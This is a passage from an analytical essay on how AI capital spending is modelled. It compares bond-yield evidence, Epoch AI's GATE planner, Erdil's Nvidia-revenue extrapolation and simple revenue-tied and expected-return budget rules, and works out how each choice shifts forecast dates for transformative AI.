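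Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the actual release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year. For windows of 15 trading days on either side of a release, a result this extreme would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. A second test, which shifts the whole series of yields forwards and backwards in time, gives 8 percent. For 30-day windows, the figures are 13 and 15 percent. These results are moderate evidence of a real effect.

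They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting website. The typical forecast for when general AI will arrive moved earlier on 17 dates and later on 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that forecasters seem to have taken as good news about AI progress.

Yields thus moved in the opposite direction from the simple formula's prediction. Read literally, Andrews and Farboodi's basic model implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. If the reductions in growth were permanent and added up over 30 releases, expected growth would have fallen by 1.5 points. It is implausible that three years of better AI led investors to expect almost no economic growth.

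Other explanations are less gloomy. AI may shift income towards wealthy people, who save more of it and buy bonds. Kung and Paron offer a rival reading in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. As Andrews and Farboodi describe it, AI growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. That fits the wealthy-saver explanation if open models spread the gains more widely.

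*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that shares most sensitive to AI outperformed the least sensitive ones by more around model releases than at other times. Investors apparently revise their expectations when AI improves, even without new sales figures. This makes the expectation-led explanation more plausible, but the evidence is about investors, not the managers who set the budgets.

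By 2026, high bond yields had become much harder to interpret. AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending* (2026) treats them as a sign that investors expect AI to raise long-term growth. But war in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz that spring, and *Progress and peril* attributes the rise in yields to higher expected inflation, tighter monetary policy and worries about public debt.

AI companies' own borrowing makes interest rates even harder to interpret as evidence of whether lenders expect AGI. When these companies sell hundreds of billions of dollars of bonds, they compete with other borrowers for the same savings and push up rates, which would happen even if every lender thought AGI was impossible. Those higher rates now matter more to the companies. Econbrowser's *Pecking Order and AI Capex Spending* (2026) notes that hyperscalers were largely insulated from bond yields while they could pay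 from internal funds.

### Where the explanations overlap

In the third quarter of 2026, free cash flow turned negative at three of the four largest hyperscalers, but all four still planned to spend heavily. Cash alone therefore did not set their budgets. AI revenue had also surged that year, so the episode cannot show whether they kept spending because of sales already made or sales they expected.

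OpenAI's flat period in the autumn was too short to separate the effects of expected returns and realized revenue on AI investment. It will be impossible to say how much each contributed to the 2026 increase until sales and forecasts move in opposite directions for a year or more.

Researchers may never be able to fully separate the effects of expected returns and rivalry on investment, because the expected return on a data centre includes business that its owner would otherwise lose to competitors. Internal forecasts might show how much of that return was expected to come from new customers and how much from keeping existing ones, but companies rarely publish them.

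### Expectation-led spending and bubbles

Calling the spending expectation-led describes companies' motives. It does not imply a bubble, in which prices rise above what an asset's likely earnings justify. Companies can spend on expectations that turn out to be right, and they can also lose money on a reasonable bet.

According to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, the danger grows if investors price shares assuming that equipment will last long, stay busy and command high prices, when it actually wears out sooner or sits idle. The falls in share prices in July 2026 suggest that shareholders were at least looking at cash flow, which is mildly reassuring.

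Caballero adds that a bubble could permanently increase the stock of AI equipment. In his model, excessive optimism raises share prices, which leads companies to build more of it. The equipment then takes over work from people, so more income goes to the owners of capital, who save much of it. Their savings eventually lower interest rates, which makes a larger stock of equipment affordable even after share prices have fallen. If share prices fall before companies have built enough, the economy returns to where it started.

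The model shows that this is possible, but its numbers are only illustrative, so it doesn't estimate how much building would be enough. AI equipment also wears out quickly, whereas the track that railway investors funded in the 1840s was useful for generations. If servers last six years and a crash came in 2030, companies would have to replace most of the servers they bought in 2024 just when money was hardest to raise.

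## 2025 and 2026: how newer timeline models treat spending

Epoch AI's GATE applies the expected-return rule more completely than the other newer timeline models, and its recommended spending is about 60 times what the hyperscalers spent in 2025. Other forecasters extrapolate chip sales, fix a spending path in advance, or use a lab's plans.

### GATE's planner

The imaginary planner in *GATE* controls the output of the whole world economy and maximizes this sum over all future time:

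∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × (c(t)^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt

Here c(t) is consumption per person at time t, β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and g is population growth. The number η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The planner faces one budget constraint:

consumption + chips + chip research + software research + other capital ≤ world output

This constraint does not include AI revenue. The planner could invest nearly all of the world's output in AI, and invests less only because people also want to consume today.

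The reward for investing is automation. The share of tasks that AI can do, f, rises with effective compute C:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C / C₀) / log(T / C₀)

The share of tasks AI can do starts at f₀, begins to rise when compute passes C₀, and reaches 100 percent at T. If AI can do 20 percent of tasks at first and needs 10,000 times more compute to do all of them, each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 percentage points. In the standard version, the planner knows this curve in advance.

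What stops the planner from buying every chip at once is an adjustment cost. Chip factories take years to build, so a sudden rise in orders pushes up the cost of each chip. GATE's cost formula implies that

cost of the last chip = normal cost × (1 + a × x)^(χ − 1)

where x is the year's purchases divided by the existing stock, and a and χ set how severe the bottlenecks are. Epoch AI uses values of χ above 2. With χ = 3 and a = 1, a planner who buys as many chips in a year as the world already has pays four times the normal cost for the last one. Buying three times the existing stock raises that to 16 times. It is therefore cheaper to spread purchases over several years. Chips also lose about 30 percent of their value a year, which is another reason to wait.

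### The $25 trillion recommendation

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the planner's best AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output, even with these costs. Vanguard's figure for hyperscaler capex that year is $416 billion. The planner accepts very large costs to get AI that can do all human work sooner, because workers around the world earn roughly $50 trillion a year and such AI would produce much of that value.

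A rough calculation shows why companies would not do the same. Suppose that spending $25 trillion a year for ten years leads to full automation, which is then worth $50 trillion a year forever. At a 10 percent discount rate, the present value of the spending is about $154 trillion and that of the benefit is about $193 trillion, so the planner goes ahead. Companies that could keep only a tenth of the benefit would get about $19 trillion and lose most of what they spent.

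GATE has an optional component, the R&D wedge, that accounts for benefits investors cannot collect. When Potlogea and Ho set it so that research looked only a tenth as productive, the recommended investment for 2025 barely changed, probably because the wedge applies only to research and the planner still counts the full social benefit of the chips.

Uncertainty makes more difference. In Potlogea and Ho's test, the planner gives a 50 percent chance that AI can never do more than 30 percent of tasks and a 50 percent chance that it can eventually do all of them. With this and the R&D wedge switched on, investment falls to about 15 percent of world output, or roughly $16 trillion. (Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* gives over a fifth of output even under uncertainty, perhaps with milder settings.)

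The planner also learns differently from an investor. The two automation curves are identical up to 30 percent, so nothing that happens before that point can change the planner's beliefs. A year of poor AI sales would not affect the budget, whereas real shareholders reacted to a single quarter's cash flow in July 2026.

Potlogea and Ho did not know why actual investment was so much lower. They suggested that investors might expect regulation or heavy taxes, might not know what it costs to automate physical work, or might assume that life will go on as normal. They accepted that GATE could be wrong in ways that investors can see, but still took the result as some evidence that the world was investing too little in AI.

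That evidence is weak. The same default settings predict that the world economy will grow 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves called extremely unlikely. The investment figure depends on the same assumptions about automation. No company could have raised $25 trillion in 2025, whatever return it expected.

Planned spending is much lower in another planner model. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to a standard model of the climate and the economy. If AI matters about as much as earlier information technology, the planner's optimal AI investment is about 2 percent of output in 2050 and 3.3 percent in 2100, assuming weak climate policy. If AI is more like an industrial revolution, the figure for 2100 is 5.1 percent. For comparison, AI capex of nearly $1 trillion in 2026 was about 1 percent of world output. GATE's figure of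 a quarter of output therefore comes from its assumption that AI can soon do most work, and not from the planner's foresight alone.

### Greenblatt's review

Epoch AI asked outside readers to review GATE. In *GATE review*, the economist Ben Golub praised it as "a rich analytical framework" and expected it to have a real impact. In *Comments from Ryan*, published by Epoch AI, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that GATE handles how AI revenue pays for more chip factories better than earlier models do. But he thought some of its assumptions were "fatal" because they amount to ignoring superhuman performance. AI that is much faster or better than people at research might improve software, or even chipmaking, far more quickly than GATE allows.

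Greenblatt also noted that GATE does not separate the compute used for research experiments from the compute used for training and for serving customers. This matters for spending, because most of a lab's research compute goes to work other than final training runs. (Greenblatt spent about three hours on the review and skimmed some sections.)

In a later essay, Potlogea and Ho respond to this kind of criticism without mentioning Greenblatt. They agree that GATE effectively rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves rapidly without many more chips. In GATE, software could improve that fast only if the whole economy also grew by something like 1,000 percent a year. They argue that sceptics find the model too aggressive while some AI researchers find it too cautious, and that both extremes are probably overconfident. But both objections could be right,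 because GATE could overstate what investors will pay and also understate what AI can do with the money.

### Erdil's extrapolation of Nvidia's sales

Ege Erdil initiated the GATE project, according to Epoch AI, but his own forecast is much slower than GATE's. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, meaning any job that people can do from home. Erdil starts from Nvidia's revenue because the company publishes it every quarter and sells to the whole industry.

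Erdil first estimates the revenue that would correspond to full automation. Remote jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States, which produces a quarter of world output. Multiplying by four gives $30 trillion, which he lowers to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. He then considers three ways for Nvidia's revenue to reach that level. The table starts from Nvidia's annualized revenue of $157 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025.

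| Growth of Nvidia's revenue | Annualized revenue by October 2026 | Reaches $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Adds $20 billion of annualized revenue every quarter | $297 billion | About 2270 |
| Growth rate falls about 30 percent with each doubling | Not given | About 2045 |
| Constant growth rate | $450 billion to $530 billion | 2032 or 2033 |
| Actual | $463 billion | |

Erdil thought the middle path most plausible and gave full automation within ten years about a 30 percent chance. Fast-growing industries usually slow down. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, about ten times, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* cites data on young software companies whose growth rates fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles, so a 30 percent fall is, if anything, optimistic. OpenAI and Anthropic have broken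 that pattern by more than doubling their revenue each year even after it reached billions of dollars.

Nvidia's growth has not slowed so far either. Its revenue grew at a yearly rate of about 64 percent in the first nine months after January 2025. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, revenue was $115.8 billion, 103 percent more than a year earlier and almost three times its January 2025 level. Under Erdil's rule, that increase should have cut the growth rate by about 43 percent, but growth rose instead. Growth may slow soon. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that the company forecasts 75 percent growth for the year that begins in early 2027, which is close to 30 percent below the latest rate.

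A bigger problem is the $20 trillion threshold. It measures what customers would pay for the work, but Nvidia receives only the part spent on its chips. In Cahn's calculation, customers have to pay about four dollars for each dollar of Nvidia's sales. At that ratio, Nvidia would need only $5 trillion of revenue, or two fewer doublings. If growth is constant, this shortens the timeline by about two years. If growth slows by 30 percent with each doubling, the last two of the seven doublings take more than half the time, so Erdil's 20 years would shrink to about nine.

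Erdil's second argument for 20 years does not depend on the threshold. He expects AI to do all remote work only when the world's AI chips can match the computing power of all human brains. By his estimates, this could happen in about 20 years if chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them. He assumes the $10 trillion figure, which he calls generous, rather than deriving it from a spending rule.

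He also observed that AI revenue per chip had been flat since ChatGPT, at about $10,000 a year per H100 equivalent, and did not expect it to rise dramatically until the whole economy was automated. That now looks too pessimistic, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue more than quadrupled in 2026, while the world's AI computing capacity grew about 2.6-fold in a year.

Erdil calls his method a revenue extrapolation, but it uses Nvidia's revenue, which is other companies' spending, some of it funded by investors. The extrapolation therefore projects forward current expectations of returns as well as current demand. A forecast based on money from customers would have to use AI sales, which start lower and have been growing faster.

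### The reassessment of Davidson's model

In Davidson's 2023 model, spending speeds up once AI visibly automates work. In a 2025 reassessment, John Crox kept the model but updated its inputs, which moved the projected date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to about 2030. One change was faster growth in effective compute, described in the previous sections. The other was an estimate that 2024 AI systems could already do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, which lowered the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². Either change alone gives a date in the early to mid-2030s.

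Crox built year-by-year scenarios in a spreadsheet and set the spending path by hand. Companies were spending about 2.5 times as much each year, and with better chips, training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Crox thought this growth could last only until around 2030. After that, each leading company would have to pay hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres to train its next model and roughly as much again to serve customers, for a total near $1 trillion. Companies were unlikely to spend that much unless AGI looked very close.

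The central scenario therefore slows the growth of training compute in steps, from fourfold a year to threefold in 2027, 2.75-fold in 2028 and 2.5-fold in 2030. Over those three years alone, compute grows about 21-fold, instead of the 64-fold that fourfold annual growth would produce. Crox also slows algorithmic progress, but by half as much, in case labs cannot keep hiring good researchers at the same pace.

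The spreadsheet leaves out the most distinctive part of Davidson's model, in which better AI leads to larger budgets. Crox accepted this because the effect comes late, as AI contributes little to research until about a year before full automation. In the full model, once companies notice what AI can do, spending on chips grows by 19 percent a year. Raising that rate to 40 percent brings the final period of rapid progress forward by only about four months.

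The slowdown had not begun by 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute bills grew three- to fourfold, faster than the 2.5-fold growth that Crox started from. The scenario also underestimated costs. It assumed that companies would train the leading models of 2027 in data centres costing about $10 billion, but Crox later agreed that the data centres would probably cost more. A lab that can afford its final training run may still be unable to afford its whole compute bill.

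The claim about $1 trillion is harder to test. Anthropic's commitments are already close to that sum, though spread over many years. But Amodei thought very powerful AI could be only a year or two away, so the exception may already apply to his company. Because Crox's condition depends on what managers believe about AGI, large budgets alone cannot refute the claim.

*Slowdown After 2028* makes the exception depend on sales instead. It argues that funding cannot sustain the present pace of scaling beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, repeating this decade's growth in training compute would take until about 2050. If AI research went very well but customers were slow to buy, spending would keep rising under Crox's condition and stall under this one.

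### The AI Futures Project's fixed inputs

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published a new model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) mainly extrapolates the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The evaluation group METR developed this measure, called a time horizon. The forecast then adjusts for how much AI speeds up its own development.

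The model uses yearly figures, chosen in advance, for the leading AI project's compute and number of human researchers. Spending is therefore exogenous, so the project does not get a larger budget if AI turns out to be unusually useful in a simulation. The forecasters expect growth to slow as projects reach limits on chip production, investment, hiring and energy. The AI Futures Project told a reader that the growth it projects in both compute and staff slows over time.

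Assumptions about spending affect the forecast less than assumptions about research. With median settings, the group's earlier model predicted a superhuman coder, an AI that codes as well as the best human engineers but much faster and in many copies, in January 2027. The new model predicts December 2031, about five years later. Slower growth in compute and staff accounts for about one year of the difference, and counting the compute needed for experiments accounts for another. A lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can code at that level adds about two years, and other settings add the last. A correction in January 2026 moved the new date back slightly but did not concern spending.

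The forecasters use revenue only outside the model, to decide how far to trust its results. They put frontier AI companies' revenue at about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, and calculated that on this trend it would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, by the end of 2031. They gave this extrapolation some weight, although every earlier technology industry has levelled off long before that point.

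Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, also said in advance that he would expect advanced AI sooner if AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026, and later if it only doubled or grew less. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue is on course to grow more than fourfold, which by his test is evidence for an earlier date. He was using revenue as evidence of how capable AI is. Higher revenue would not raise the compute in the model unless someone changed the compute series by hand.

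### Capability forecasts when compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what a spending slowdown would do to the same measure. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms, and that better algorithms come from running more experiments. Since time horizons and OpenAI's research compute had both grown at steady rates, they derive a simple rule:

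growth of time horizon = constant × growth of research compute

If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. Its doubling time had been about seven months, so it would become 14.

The delay is longer for harder tasks. If compute growth halves two years from now, a milestone three doublings away still arrives on time, in 21 months. A milestone ten doublings away would have taken 70 months without the slowdown. Now the first 3.4 or so doublings take 24 months and the remaining 6.6 take 92, at about 14 months each instead of seven, so it arrives almost four years late.

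For future compute, Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's spending forecast to 2030, in which growth slows after about 2028, and assume that growth then continues at the 2030 rate. In their projection, AI that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a month arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend, and AI that succeeds 80 percent of the time arrives seven years later than on that trend.

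Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Time horizon rose with compute roughly as the theory requires, although the gains tapered off somewhat for the largest models. They call this evidence limited. Their rule also assumes that experiments, not researchers, limit algorithmic progress. If AI could do much of the research itself, progress might continue while compute slowed, a possibility that Greenblatt says GATE leaves out.

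Recent progress doesn't fit the rule very well. The AI Futures Project estimates a doubling time of about four months since labs began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four makes growth 75 percent faster. By the rule, growth in research compute should have sped up as much, but Whitfill and colleagues' own series for OpenAI rises steadily through 2025.

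Newer plans also suggest a smaller slowdown, at least for the next year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI expects its data centre capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Applied to power alone, the rule then lengthens a seven-month doubling time to about 8.4 months.

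Money is not the only thing that could slow compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a lab has to wait for investments of different sizes:

| Size of investment | What it requires | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
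| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in a lab's budget takes longer than the last, so the budget's annual growth rate falls even if investors are always willing to fund it. Nobody can base the largest of these investments on current demand alone, because AI sales in 2026 are a poor guide to what a factory opening in 2031 will earn.

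### Between past revenue and perfect foresight

The table orders the models by what they base spending on, from past revenue alone to perfect knowledge of the future. The first row is a simple rule that ties spending to revenue, and none of the newer models uses it.

| Model | What sets spending | Effect of one bad year for AI sales |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue-tied rule | Last year's AI revenue | Budget falls the next year |
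| *Slowdown After 2028* | Present trend, then commercial success | None until about 2029, then a possible stall |
| Erdil | Past chip sales, with growth slowing | None unless chip orders also fall |
| AI Futures Project | A path fixed in advance | None unless the forecasters change the path |
| Crox | A path that slows unless AGI looks close | None unless AGI looks further away |
| Whitfill and colleagues | OpenAI's own forecast | None unless OpenAI revises its forecast |
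| GATE with uncertainty | A planner with two possible futures | None |
| GATE | A planner who knows the future | None |

The order of the middle rows is a matter of judgement, because a spending path fixed in advance does not respond to revenue or expectations once the model is running. Where such a path belongs in the order depends on why the forecaster chose it.

Actual spending falls between past revenue and GATE's perfect-foresight figure, far from either. Hyperscaler capex in 2025 was about 21 times the AI sales that companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, and GATE's $25 trillion was about 60 times that capex. On a logarithmic scale, spending was a little less than halfway from past revenue to perfect foresight. Excluding about $150 billion of ordinary capex moves it slightly closer to past revenue.

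In 2026 the labs moved in the same direction, as their compute bills fell relative to the previous year's revenue. Whitfill and colleagues' approach probably best matches how labs behave over one or two years, since they have already signed contracts for most of the capacity they will use in that time. Over longer periods, it leaves out the lenders and shareholders who have to pay for the labs' plans.

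## How the choice of spending rule moves a forecast date

Forecasters who disagree tenfold about spending may disagree by only a year or two about when transformative AI will arrive, because effective compute has been growing so quickly that it soon makes up for a low starting estimate. The date moves further when the spending rule also changes how fast budgets grow.

### From a spending error to a delay

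Suppose a forecaster's training budgets are too low by the same factor k every year, and the rest of the forecast is right. Projected effective compute is then k times too low as well. It has to grow by a further factor of k to reach any threshold, so if it grows by a factor of G each year,

delay in years = ln k / ln G

Astral Codex Ten gives two values for G: the 3.6 that Cotra and Davidson expected and the 10.7 observed since.

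| Spending too low by a factor of | Delay if G is 3.6 | Delay if G is 10.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 10 | 1.8 years | 1.0 years |
| 17 | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 100 | 3.6 years | 1.9 years |

OpenAI's total compute bill in 2024 was 17 times the cost of its largest training run. A forecaster who confuses the two moves the forecast date by one or two years.

The formula assumes that the error stays the same size. If the spending rule also slows growth from G to G′, and the threshold is M times today's effective compute, the delay is

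(ln M + ln k) / ln G′ − ln M / ln G

The superforecasters of 2022 made both errors. Their spending figure for 2024 was 11 times too low, and they had it growing by only about 8.5 percent a year after that. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and computation per dollar grows 1.49-fold. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, G is 15.6, while the superforecasters' spending growth gives a G′ of only 4.9. For a threshold 1,000 times the 2024 level, the starting error alone delays the forecast date by about 0.9 years, and the two errors together delay it by 3.4 years.

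### Three rules with the same revenue

A small model can show what happens when the rules differ only in timing. It treats OpenAI and Anthropic as one company and runs from 2026 to 2032 on these assumptions:

- The labs have $77 billion of revenue and a $79 billion compute bill in 2026.
- Revenue triples in 2027, doubles in 2028, grows 50 percent in 2029 and then grows 25 percent a year. You and Bye describe a slowdown like this as the natural expectation for a maturing industry, though growth in 2026 showed little sign of it.
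- Sixty cents of each dollar of sales can go to compute. At Anthropic the figure was 58 cents in the third quarter of 2026 and 48 cents in the second, by Sacra's figures.
- Investors want a return of 10 percent.
- A dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation each year, and algorithms improve threefold.
- The largest training run takes a constant share of the compute bill.

With R(t) for revenue and B(t) for the compute bill, the first two rules are:

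revenue-tied: B(t) = 0.6 × R(t−1)

expected-return: B(t) = 0.6 × R(t+1) / 1.1

Under the expected-return rule, compute pays off one year later, and investors forecast that year's sales correctly. They spend as much as they can while still expecting a 10 percent return. This rule is far cruder than the planner in *GATE*, but it is easy to check by hand.

The mixed rule follows the expected-return budget but caps spending at 0.6 × R(t) plus whatever remains of a $200 billion pool of outside money, which the labs can spend only once. The $200 billion is a rough guess based on Anthropic, which had $131 billion on hand according to Mowshowitz. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic offered 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, worth $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. OpenAI can raise money too, so $200 billion may be low for both labs.

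In the last column of the table, the compute bill triples every year, roughly as it did at the two labs from 2023 to 2026. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Revenue | Revenue-tied | Expected-return | Mixed | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 77 | 79 | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| 2027 | 231 | 46 | 252 | 252 | 237 |
| 2028 | 462 | 139 | 378 | 364 | 711 |
| 2029 | 693 | 277 | 473 | 416 | 2,133 |
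| 2030 | 866 | 416 | 591 | 520 | 6,399 |
| 2031 | 1,083 | 520 | 738 | 650 | 19,197 |
| 2032 | 1,354 | 650 | 923 | 812 | 57,591 |

The effective compute of the largest run, relative to 2026, is

E(t) = B(t) / 79 × (1.49 × 3)^(t − 2026)

| Year | Revenue-tied | Expected-return | Mixed | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2.6 | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| 2028 | 35 | 96 | 92 | 180 |
| 2029 | 310 | 530 | 470 | 2,400 |
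| 2030 | 2,100 | 3,000 | 2,600 | 32,000 |
| 2031 | 12,000 | 17,000 | 15,000 | 430,000 |
| 2032 | 66,000 | 93,000 | 82,000 | 5.8 million |
| Reaches 1,000 | February 2030 | November 2029 | December 2029 | February 2029 |

(The dates treat each year's figure as the value in the middle of that year. The threshold of 1,000 is only an example.)

The three rules reach the threshold within about three months of one another, although their 2027 budgets differ by a factor of more than five. Apart from the discount for investors' returns, the revenue-tied budget equals the expected-return budget from two years earlier. Better chips and algorithms would increase effective compute about 4.5-fold a year even with a flat budget, so a two-year delay in funding delays progress by much less than two years. The gap between the budgets also narrows as revenue growth slows, because last year's sales become a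 better guide to next year's.

Neither rule fully matches the labs' actual spending and commitments. The revenue-tied rule would cut their combined compute bill to $46 billion in 2027, when Anthropic alone owes $70 billion within 12 months. The expected-return rule would have set the 2026 bill at $126 billion, well above the actual $79 billion. The labs ordered much of that year's capacity before sales took off, and the expected-return rule would have given $79 billion if they had expected about $145 billion of revenue in 2027.

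### When low budgets reduce sales

The model assumes the same revenue under every spending rule. This overstates revenue under the revenue-tied rule because it leaves out the compute feedback loop, in which a lab with a much smaller budget would also sell less.

If having half the effective compute reduces sales by about a quarter, 2027 revenue under the revenue-tied rule is $117 billion instead of $231 billion, and the 2028 budget is $70 billion instead of $139 billion. The largest run then reaches the threshold in May 2030, six months later than under the expected-return rule instead of three. The one-quarter figure is a guess, but any positive effect of compute on sales makes the date later.

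### How the error changes sign

If the labs follow the mixed rule, a forecaster using the revenue-tied rule will underestimate their budgets, especially at first. The forecast is less than a fifth of the actual budget in 2027 and two-thirds of it in 2029. The forecast starts so low because investors in 2027 are already funding the labs in expectation of sales that the forecaster will not count until later.

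A forecaster who extends the trend makes the opposite mistake and gets a threshold date that is nine months too early. In 2027 the trend is close to the mixed budget, at $237 billion against $252 billion, which might encourage the forecaster to trust it. In 2028 the outside money runs out and sales growth slows, so the trend is about twice the mixed budget. By 2029 it is five times as large.

Fitting the revenue-tied rule to recent data doesn't solve the problem. The labs' 2026 compute bill was about 4.5 times their 2025 revenue. A forecaster who uses 4.5 as the constant gets a budget of about $350 billion in 2027 and $2.1 trillion in 2029. That error is as large as the trend's, even though the rule follows revenue. If s is compute spending as a share of the same year's revenue and q is the growth factor of revenue, the constant in the rule is

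a = s × q

In 2026 the labs spent slightly more than their revenue on compute, and revenue grew more than fourfold, so a, the ratio of compute spending to the previous year's revenue, was about 4.5. If a stays at that level once revenue grows only 25 percent a year, the labs would have to spend 3.6 times their current revenue on compute.

The supply of chips can also end the trend. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 percent within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the total.

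Quadrupling the world's AI compute every year would require capex to grow about 2.7-fold annually, assuming a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, capex would pass $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates the economy. Without that acceleration, it still does not expect progress to stop abruptly, because a flat capex budget adds chips every year and the chips keep improving.

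### Sensitivity to the funding limit

The next table changes how much outside money the labs can get and what investors expect.

| Outside funding | Outside money used, 2027 to 2029 | Reaches 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | December 2029 |
| $200 billion, once | $200 billion | December 2029 |
| Unlimited, with accurate expectations | $271 billion | November 2029 |
| Unlimited, if investors always expect sales to triple next year | $1.4 trillion | May 2029 |
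| Whatever the trend requires | $2.2 trillion | February 2029 |

The $200 billion pool does not change the date, because the labs have spent it by the end of 2028 and the largest run passes the threshold in 2029. The pool would bring forward an earlier milestone, 100 times the 2026 level, by less than two months. These estimates understate the value of early money, which also pays for research that later models can use.

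Outside money moves the forecast date more if it keeps arriving. If investors made the labs' budgets twice as large every year as they would otherwise be, the delay formula gives a date about five months earlier, since effective compute is growing 5.6-fold a year around the threshold. To provide that much money, investors would have to be much more optimistic than the revenue path justifies.

Sources disagree about how close the labs are to a funding limit. Epoch AI argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate constraint, and reports that the companies behind Anthropic's $35 billion chip deal want to support more than 20 gigawatts of deployments by 2028. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a gigawatt at $38 billion, so 20 gigawatts would cost about $760 billion up front. An article in The Information describes capital as the primary bottleneck, citing estimates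 of up to $50 billion per gigawatt and nearly $7 trillion in total investment by 2030.

Both views can be right for different years, because lenders may readily fund the next few data centres but refuse to fund a programme six or ten times as large. The sums lenders would fund are also construction costs rather than rent, so a modeller cannot simply add them to the labs' $200 billion.

### Sensitivity to the training share

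The dates above depend on changes in the largest training run's share of compute spending, but not on its starting level, because the threshold is a multiple of the 2026 run. GPT-4.5's final run took about 6 percent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. If the largest run's share halves by the time the labs near the threshold, the date under the mixed rule comes about five months later. If the share rises from 6 to 20 percent, the date comes about eight months earlier. Either change moves the date more than the choice between the three rules does.

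Such changes are plausible. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI had found that it could improve the model faster with more training after the main run. Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to use more training compute again. In the other direction, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will use about 20 percent of its compute for training runs in 2027, 35 percent for experiments, and 20 percent for generating training data.

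A threshold stated in operations, such as 10³⁰, adds another uncertainty, because the modeller has to convert dollars into computation:

operations per dollar = peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600 / price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. Denain and Wu use utilization of 15 to 35 percent for the main stage of training, and chip prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour. The most favourable combination gives 4.7 times as many operations per dollar as the least favourable. Under the mixed rule, that difference moves the forecast date by nearly 11 months.

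Developers may also find it harder to turn money into larger training runs. Epoch AI finds that the length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year, and that runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile. If this trend continues, runs will reach that limit around 2027. Developers would then have to use more chips at once to keep scaling up runs at the same rate.

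### Sensitivity to algorithmic progress

The dates are close together partly because algorithms in the model improve threefold a year. If they improve by 30 percent a year, as Cotra and Davidson assumed, the model reaches the threshold in June 2030 under the trend and in about March 2033 under the mixed rule. The gap grows from nine months to almost three years, so an early timeline model with slow algorithmic progress was much more sensitive to its spending rule than a current one is.

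Faster algorithmic progress makes a forecast date less sensitive to spending errors. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes a warning in Anthropic's filing that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, a tenfold spending error would move the forecast date by less than ten months, even with budgets growing only 25 percent a year. But algorithmic progress probably depends on research compute, so a modeller should not assume that it would continue unchanged after a large cut in spending.

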